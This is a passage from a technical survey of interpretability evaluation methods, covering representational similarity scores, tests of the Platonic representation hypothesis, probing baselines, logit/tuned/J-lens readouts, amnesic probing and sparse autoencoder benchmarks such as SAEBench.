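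Ding and colleagues argued that a distance score should rise for changes that affect what a network can do and stay low for changes that don't. They first compared BERT models pretrained from different seeds. Layer 7 of one model was further by PWCCA from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model, so the effect of the seed outweighed even large differences in depth. CKA did better on this test but failed a second, in which the team deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. CKA crossed that threshold only after 97% of the components were deleted, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance crossed it with about 85% of components deleted and an accuracy of 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and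 an accuracy of 75%.

They then measured how well each score's ranking of models matched the ranking by actual differences in accuracy. The table gives Spearman correlations, for which 1 is a perfect match:

| What varied between the models | Difference in accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
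| Fine-tuning seed | Test of a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA and PWCCA each do well on some rows and poorly on others, while the Procrustes distance is usually close to the best. No score does well on the last two rows. The third row also complicates the first test, because models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had accuracies from 0% to nearly 60% on the shortcut test. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that had looked like noise therefore tracked a real difference in behaviour.

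*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark, found no measure that was best overall. It compared 24 measures on six tests, using 14 architectures for text, images and graphs. Two tests compare a score with differences in models' accuracy or predictions. Three check whether the score separates groups of models trained differently, for instance on correct labels or random ones. The last checks whether the score falls as two layers get further apart. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs. The Jaccard index of neighbour lists did best for vision.

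CKA ranks first in language on average, but it does poorly on some tests. One test adds an artificial feature to the training data that predicts the label more reliably for some groups of models than for others. On BERT, CKA scored 0.38 at separating these groups and the Jaccard index scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Preprocessing also affects the results. Two versions of the Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale the matrices to a norm of 1. When the task was to separate BERT models by how many of their training labels were random, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled version 0.86. Except in the test of layer order, the benchmark uses only final-layer activations, so its rankings may not hold for middle layers.

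### Similarity between languages in 21 models

A multilingual model can represent a French sentence and its English translation in similar ways, and several scores measure how similar the two representations are. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compares four of these scores on 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, from five families (BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3). The inputs were 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages.

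- Linear CKA compares the relations among sentences in one language with the relations among their translations.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) takes each coordinate's correlation between sentences and their translations, ignores its sign and averages over coordinates.
- Mixture-model dominance keeps only the principal components that hold 98% of the variance and fits a mixture of bell curves to each language's tokens. It is the share of tokens that fit another language's curves better than their own.
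- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) finds each token's five nearest neighbours in the full space. It combines how often those neighbours include other languages with how many of the other languages appear among them.

As an outside check, the team fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it on the same tasks in up to nine other languages. If a model's languages share representations, what it learns in English should transfer. They correlated each score with the average accuracy in the other languages:

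| Score | Correlation with transfer | Same, controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |
| Mixture-model dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |

The last column comes from shuffling the transfer results only within each model family. ANC fails this test, so its high correlation mostly reflects differences between families. Without the mainly English OPT models, the correlation falls to 0.78 for ILO and 0.64 for ANC.

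Mixture-model dominance fails because of anisotropy, the tendency of activation vectors to point the same way. In every model where it was high, two dimensions held 98% of the variance at the layer where it peaked, so the method discarded all but two of up to 5,120 dimensions. Probes that Holmström and colleagues trained to identify a token's language did no better than chance in the two retained dimensions, but were 96% to 99% accurate in the discarded ones. The tokens looked mixed because the projection had removed the dimensions that distinguished the languages. XGLM-4.5B has the opposite problem. Its variance spreads over thousands of dimensions, and its dominance is only 0.03, the same as OPT-6.7B's, although it transfers far better (0.55 against 0.41). ILO does separate the two models, with scores of 0.44 for XGLM-4.5B and 0.15 for OPT-6.7B.

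CKA varied little across all 21 models, from 0.58 to 0.73. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the shared direction of the vectors, which makes everything look similar, but CKA subtracts the mean and with it any constant offset, so this can't be the whole explanation. A more likely cause is that a few high-variance directions determine most of the score, as in the worked example. CKA's invariance to rotation may also make it less useful here. If a model stored French sentences as an exact copy of the English ones, rotated into separate dimensions, CKA would be 1, but a classifier trained on the English vectors could fail completely on the French ones. Invariance to rotation makes sense for comparing two models, because their coordinates are unrelated, but within one model the later layers apply the same weights to both languages, so a rotation between them matters.

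The evidence for ILO is also limited. ILO measures local mixing of languages, which is close to what transfer requires. The sample was small, with 21 models from five families, and the ten languages are all fairly well represented in training data. Anisotropy did not visibly harm the models themselves, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic and transferred best. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the number of dimensions in use and the average cosine alongside any sharing score.

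### Do different models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or from images. For their main evidence, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They found that better language models had a higher nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 10) with the vision models.

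*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can score higher by chance. The first is through width. Even if two representations are unrelated, the entries of YᵀX are not exactly zero in a finite sample, and a wider model has more of them. For random representations with equal variance in each of d coordinates, linear CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.8 with 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 inputs. Real activations have uneven variance, and the participation ratio roughly takes the place of d. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1) at any width, or 0.01 in this setting. The second is through depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could score high by chance.

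Uncorrected scores can be misleading. For example, in *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems, fewer than the number of coordinates in the models' activation vectors. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first predict whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. They conclude that models agree on how to encode a problem but not on how to solve it. However, models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The high CKA in the earlier layers is therefore weak evidence that training made the models alike.

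Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They randomly reassign captions to images, repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, and do this many times. If s is the real score and τ is the 95th percentile of these scores, the corrected score is:

s_cal = max((s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a perfect score remains 1. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original data, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the one for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, and that there is little evidence of convergence in overall geometry.

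You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identity of neighbours, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. They added a measure based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all inputs with the shortest total length, and counted the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction, this measure also rose with capability. They then gave shared links or neighbours less credit when their distances differed between the models. As they made this penalty stricter, the trend flattened for both measures. The models therefore match in which inputs are related, but much less in how far apart those inputs are. The evidence that this match is global is weaker, because a minimum spanning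 tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Across the 204 pairs, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968, so they may measure nearly the same thing.

Even the surviving neighbour agreement is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours can be quite unlike it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept k at 10 and enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same type kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone does not explain the drop. When k was set to 1% of the collection, the overlap between images and text was stable, as in the worked example where two representations share only some of their dimensions. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, but identical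 representations would agree at every level of detail.

Whether better language models agree more with vision models also depends on how many nearest neighbours are compared. With a million images, better language models no longer had a clearly higher overlap at k = 10, though they did when k was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original analysis with 55 language models. When capability was measured by reasoning benchmarks, the recent models departed from the predicted trend and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled out, although the trend partly continued on tests closer to next-word prediction. Longer captions raised agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions isn't the only obstacle. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch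 is a property of the data and expect it to persist at any scale.

Vision and language models agree, well beyond chance, on which broad groups of inputs belong together, and this agreement has generally grown with capability, at least until recently. The evidence does not support the rest of the hypothesis, that the models converge on a single representation with the same distances and fine detail.

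In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared 23 language models from five families using a version of CKA that subtracts the chance level. For each of 1,456 words, they found the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. In late layers, the arrangement of these directions had an average CKA of 0.78 between families, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The unembedding vectors alone gave 0.64, so the layers add to the agreement. Similarity rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, whereas it would have kept rising if larger models had continued to converge.

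They also tested the match by fitting a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and using it to map the directions for other words from the first model to the second. Adding the mapped directions to the second model's activations produced 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. A similar rotation worked between a text-only Llama model and the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL. Adding the direction from "dog" to "elephant" to the activations for a photo of a dog made the model answer "elephant". This is compatible with the results of Koepke and colleagues, because telling a dog from an elephant requires only broad categories. Distinguishing two photos of similar dogs would be a harder test.

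## Scores from probes and vocabulary readouts

Similarity scores compare two representations without identifying the information in either. A probe tests one representation for one labelled property, such as each word's part of speech. To train a linear probe, a researcher records an activation vector h for each of many tokens and leaves the transformer itself unchanged. The probe gives each possible label k a probability:

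p(k | h) = entry k of softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b, to minimize the average of −log p for the correct labels. The usual score is accuracy on tokens left out of training. A non-linear probe inserts one or more hidden layers between h and the labels, so it can find properties that no weighted sum of the coordinates reveals. Some probes read the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of h, often only a few at a time.

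A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 86% of the words in a text are not names, a probe that always answers "not a name" is 86% accurate. A strong probe can also learn the task by itself. It can usually identify the word "dog" from its vector, so it can memorise that "dog" is a noun even if the model doesn't represent nouns as a group.

### Selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags as the real task, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined:

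selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

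The large non-linear probe is slightly more accurate than the linear one but much less selective. The linear probe isn't always the better choice. A probe with two hidden layers found each word's grammatical parent with 93.9% accuracy and a selectivity of 1.9, compared with 89.0% and 6.6 for the simplest probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the model encodes some syntax non-linearly.

Selectivity and accuracy also ranked two of ELMo's layers in opposite orders. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The second layer's higher selectivity came from a 6-point drop in accuracy on random tags, probably because word identity is harder to read from that layer. It therefore doesn't establish that the second layer represents part of speech better.

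*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its method, which elicits tags through a prompt, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Judged by selectivity, the gap between those two scores, the method would rank as the worst probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests gave evidence against that ranking. Random tags depend on word identity, which the activations encode, so accuracy on the control task comes partly from the activations and not only from what the probe learns.

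A control task is most useful when it targets a shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) than their controls, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

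### Description length

A probe may need little data to learn a real pattern and much more to memorise random tags, even if it ends up equally accurate on both. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the labels are to learn by the number of bits needed to send them all to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

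The recipient doesn't have the trained probe, so the code must also cover the cost of learning it. In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. With K possible labels:

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_s log₂ p_s(labels in block s + 1)

where p_s is the probe trained on the first s blocks. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code. The variational version instead adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels. Voita and Titov used it on ELMo with a large non-linear probe that had low selectivity:

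| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 64% more bits to encode. Description length was also more stable across random seeds. It consistently ranked layer 1 above layer 2, whereas accuracy ranked layer 1 higher with one seed and lower with another.

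Probes scored by description length still need an untrained baseline. In one experiment by Voita and Titov, encoding part-of-speech labels took 483 kilobits from the word embeddings and 209 from the first layer above them. When they replaced the weights above the embeddings with random ones, encoding the labels from that layer took 273 kilobits. Random mixing of neighbouring words therefore produced about three-quarters of the saving.

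### Usable information

Ordinary mutual information measures everything that h reveals about a label to an observer with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its contents, although nobody without the key can use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear probes:

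H_V(Y | h) = lowest average −log₂ p(correct label) that any probe in V achieves using h

H_V(Y) = the same without using h

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

Suppose h has two coordinates, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe does better than giving both labels a probability of 0.5, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. A probe with a hidden layer can predict the label perfectly, so the usable information for that kind of probe is 1 bit.

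Probes can do better on later layers because a layer can convert a property into a form that a linear probe can read, which increases the usable information about that property. The activations at all positions together can't gain mutual information about the property, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before.

The choice of V determines what the score means, so two researchers can correctly report different values for the same layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version that counts only the information h adds beyond another variable. Using word identity as that variable would directly address the memorisation problem.

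### Logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens

A vocabulary readout needs no labels. It converts a residual vector from a middle layer into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Three common methods have the same form:

q = softmax(W_U norm(Mh + c))

where norm is the model's final layer normalisation and W_U is its unembedding matrix. They differ in M and c:

| Method | Matrix M | Vector c |
|---|---|---|
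| Logit lens | Identity (leaves h unchanged) | Zero |
| Tuned lens | Learned for each layer | Learned for each layer |
| J-lens | Average effect of h on the final layer | Zero |

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token is often the input token in more than half the layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, also found a systematic bias towards certain tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction over many texts differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

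The tuned lens uses a vector c to correct for the average contribution of later layers, and a matrix M to correct for changes of coordinates between layers. Both are trained by minimising the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction.

Researchers summarise a readout in several ways:

- The rank of a token is 1 plus the number of tokens with a higher probability.
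- The divergence from the final prediction p is Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)), summed over all tokens v.
- The entropy is −Σ q(v) ln q(v), the same formula as for attention weights.
- Prediction depth is the number of layers after which the top token stops changing.

Suppose a model's final probabilities are 0.6 for "Mary", 0.3 for "John" and 0.1 for "the", while a middle layer's readout has the probabilities of the two names reversed. "Mary" has rank 2 at that layer and the divergence between the two distributions is 0.21 nats, but both have an entropy of 0.90 nats because entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability.

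The choice of lens can reverse the sign of a correlation. Belrose and colleagues compared each question's prediction depth in Pythia 12B with how late in training the model settled on its answer. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

### Entropy by layer

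*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) applies the logit lens at every layer and records the entropy of each readout. In nine models, the entropy profile depended more on model family than on size. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In Gemma, it started low, rose in the middle layers and fell near the end, while Llama had a steeper rise and a longer plateau.

The profiles can also be used to identify the type of task. Ali and colleagues gave six models 2,400 prompts that asked them to continue a short story, count its words, or extract its subject or moral. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the task from the profiles with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98.

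Ali and colleagues suggest that high entropy lets a model explore more possible answers before narrowing them down. The evidence for this is weak because the logit lens works differently in different models. For example, low entropy in Gemma's first layers could be a confident readout of the input token. The classifier may also detect the form of the answer, since a word count looks very different from a story.

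### The J-lens and the problem with rank scores

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the words that a model is disposed to produce at some point, even if it isn't about to produce them. For layer ℓ, they compute:

M = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t)

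The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at position t alters the final layer at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 text samples.

The J-lens, the tuned lens and the logit lens were tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. One prompt required the model to identify Mars to answer "red". The J-lens displayed "Mars" and then "red" in a later layer, while the tuned lens displayed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. Over six sets of prompts, the J-lens was the best at ranking the intermediate word near the top, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets. It was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token prediction.

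A 2026 replication attempt on GPT-2 found the same weakness. On 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own top next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, this token's median rank was in the thousands with the J-lens and 43 or better with the logit lens. The replication used at most 150 text samples to compute M, but Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as ten were enough for their own tests.

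The replication didn't test for intermediate words, so its results don't contradict the original paper, but they leave open whether the method works on small models. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the next few tokens after that, which is harder to explain because the method averages over future positions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* does reproduce a small example on another open model.

The replication also exposed a flaw in rank scores. Many next tokens are common, so a readout that ignores the prompt and lists tokens by frequency can achieve a good median rank. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in M made the J-lens appear to outperform the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers of GPT-2 small, but only nine tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, all of them generic ones such as commas. Removing a frequency-related constant from both lenses at the first layer worsened the median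 rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens.

A lens can improve its divergence score with predictions that don't depend on the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from c, which is the same for every input. Comparing each lens with a fixed guess based on token frequencies would show how much of its score depends on the prompt.

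### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a decodable property by removing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

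Before any deletion, BERT's word accuracy was 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
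| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can read phrase boundaries from BERT's representations, but deleting that information did not lower BERT's word accuracy. Deleting information about broad part of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with about 4 for deleting random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because the method deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random deletion lowered accuracy nearly as much. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the loss of word accuracy.

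The word accuracy was so high because BERT could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at about 57%, and deleting information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively. Random deletion lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it can delete correlated properties along with the intended one. Swapping a property's value, instead of deleting it, can test whether the property plays the specific role it has in a proposed algorithm.

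Vocabulary readouts need similar tests. Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then replaced the model's activation along each direction with its average value. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Gurnee and colleagues split Sonnet 4.5's representation of each concept into a combination of up to 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its chosen item for another in either the J-lens part or the remainder, with the two parts scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped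 the J-lens part and 5% when they swapped the remainder, so most of a concept's representation had little effect on which item the model named. Some of this difference comes from the method, which selects directions for their effect on output words. The remainder may matter for other tasks.

A model can also use a property that a readout doesn't show. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage written in the past tense, the word "past" never appeared among the J-lens's top tokens, yet the model continued in the correct tense. "Past" did appear when they asked the model when the events took place.

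## Scores for the features found by sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the properties that a researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions, needs no labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the original vector, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. If only latents 17 and 902 are active, with values 3 and 4, then ĥ is 3 times direction 17 plus 4 times direction 902 plus the constant b_dec. Training minimises:

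‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The second term penalises activity, so most entries of z are zero. Researchers hope that each latent will then match one feature, meaning a property of the input that the transformer represents. Individual neurons rarely do, because most respond to several unrelated properties.

Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch, so the number kept can vary from token to token. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested subsets of its latents so that each subset can reconstruct the vector on its own.

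### Sparsity and reconstruction

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Researchers usually report it with a measure of reconstruction, such as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation vector. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. As with CKA, high-variance directions dominate. If one direction holds 95% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs only that direction scores 0.95.

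Loss recovered measures how well the transformer still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) ÷ (L_ablated − L_model)

The fraction of loss recovered is (L_ablated − L_SAE)/(L_ablated − L_model), where L_model is the transformer's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and L_ablated is its loss when zeros replace the activations. The score depends heavily on L_ablated. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.2. If zeros raise the loss to 12, the SAE recovers 8.8/9.0 = 98%. If they raise it only to 5, the same SAE recovers 1.8/2.0 = 90%. Zeroing four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B pushed its perplexity to infinity, and with such a baseline almost any SAE would recover nearly 100%. The increase in loss from using the SAE, 0.2 in both examples, does not depend on L_ablated.

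Good reconstruction at low L0 doesn't guarantee useful latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation vector its own latent. It would have perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1 but explain nothing.

### Scores for concepts

Several other scores test whether latents correspond to recognisable concepts.

To compute the automated interpretability score, or autointerp, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they share. A language model judge then receives only the description and a mix of new passages, some that activate the latent and some chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over a sample of latents.

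Sparse probing measures how few latents are needed to detect a concept. For a concept such as positive sentiment, the researcher picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a linear probe on those k alone. High accuracy at k = 1 means a single latent tracks the concept. The original version uses five datasets. A later variant called sae-probes uses 113 and tunes the probe more carefully.

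Absorption is a fault that the sparsity penalty encourages. Suppose one latent represents "starts with L" and another represents the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer latent by adding the first-letter information to the "lion" direction and leaving the general latent off. The general latent then has unpredictable exceptions. The absorption score is based on words for which a letter's main latents fail to capture the first letter and other latents supply that information instead.

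Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Suppose that in the training biographies every professor is male and every nurse is female. A probe trained to recognise professors may rely on gender. The researcher finds the N latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero and tests the probe on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) ÷ (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

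The unbiased accuracy comes from a probe trained on balanced data. If the biased probe is 60% accurate, the unbiased probe is 90% accurate, and ablation raises the biased probe's accuracy to 75%, SCR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, such as four professions, with one probe for each. The researcher zeroes the N latents that matter most to one probe and compares the damage:

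TPP = drop in that probe's accuracy − average drop in the others' accuracy

If the chosen probe drops by 20 points and the others drop by 4, the score is 0.16. The final score is the average of the scores for each choice of class.

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing related ones. For example, it copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks the model's completions. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes (the model now places Paris in Japan). The isolation score measures how often other attributes stay the same (the model still says that people in Paris speak French). The disentanglement score is the average of the two. Of all these scores, only loss recovered and RAVEL require rerunning the transformer with altered activations, since SCR and TPP ablate latents but measure the effect on a probe.

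### SAEBench

SAEBench evaluates SAEs on eight metrics. Seven are described above: loss recovered, autointerp, sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. The eighth, unlearning, tests how well suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge from a model. Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). They were slightly worse at reconstruction, which most earlier work had tried to improve.

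Many of the scores also change with L0, so if two designs are each tested at only one L0 and those values differ, a difference in sparsity can be mistaken for a difference in quality. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

### An audit of the scores

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, tested six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any variation in the results was measurement noise. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the smallest difference between two single runs that would be significant at the 95% level.

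| Score | Mean | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, top 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, top 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

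The last column is the more useful guide. SCR at 500 latents and TPP at 50 have almost the same absolute noise, and their coefficients differ mainly because their means differ. RAVEL's stability also needs careful interpretation. Its cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average had a standard deviation of only 0.001. The two scores evidently vary in opposite directions, so edits that change the target more often also disturb other attributes more often.

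Chanin then tracked the scores during the training of four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka. Each SAE was trained on 1.5 billion tokens, with 28 checkpoints. Scores for autointerp, both kinds of sparse probing and RAVEL disentanglement rose. TPP rose with 10 latents ablated but fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more. SCR also fell for all four at 500 latents, and for both BatchTopK SAEs at the standard setting of 10. Chanin treats a falling score as a sign of a bad metric. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because an SAE could improve its reconstruction while spreading some concepts over more latents.

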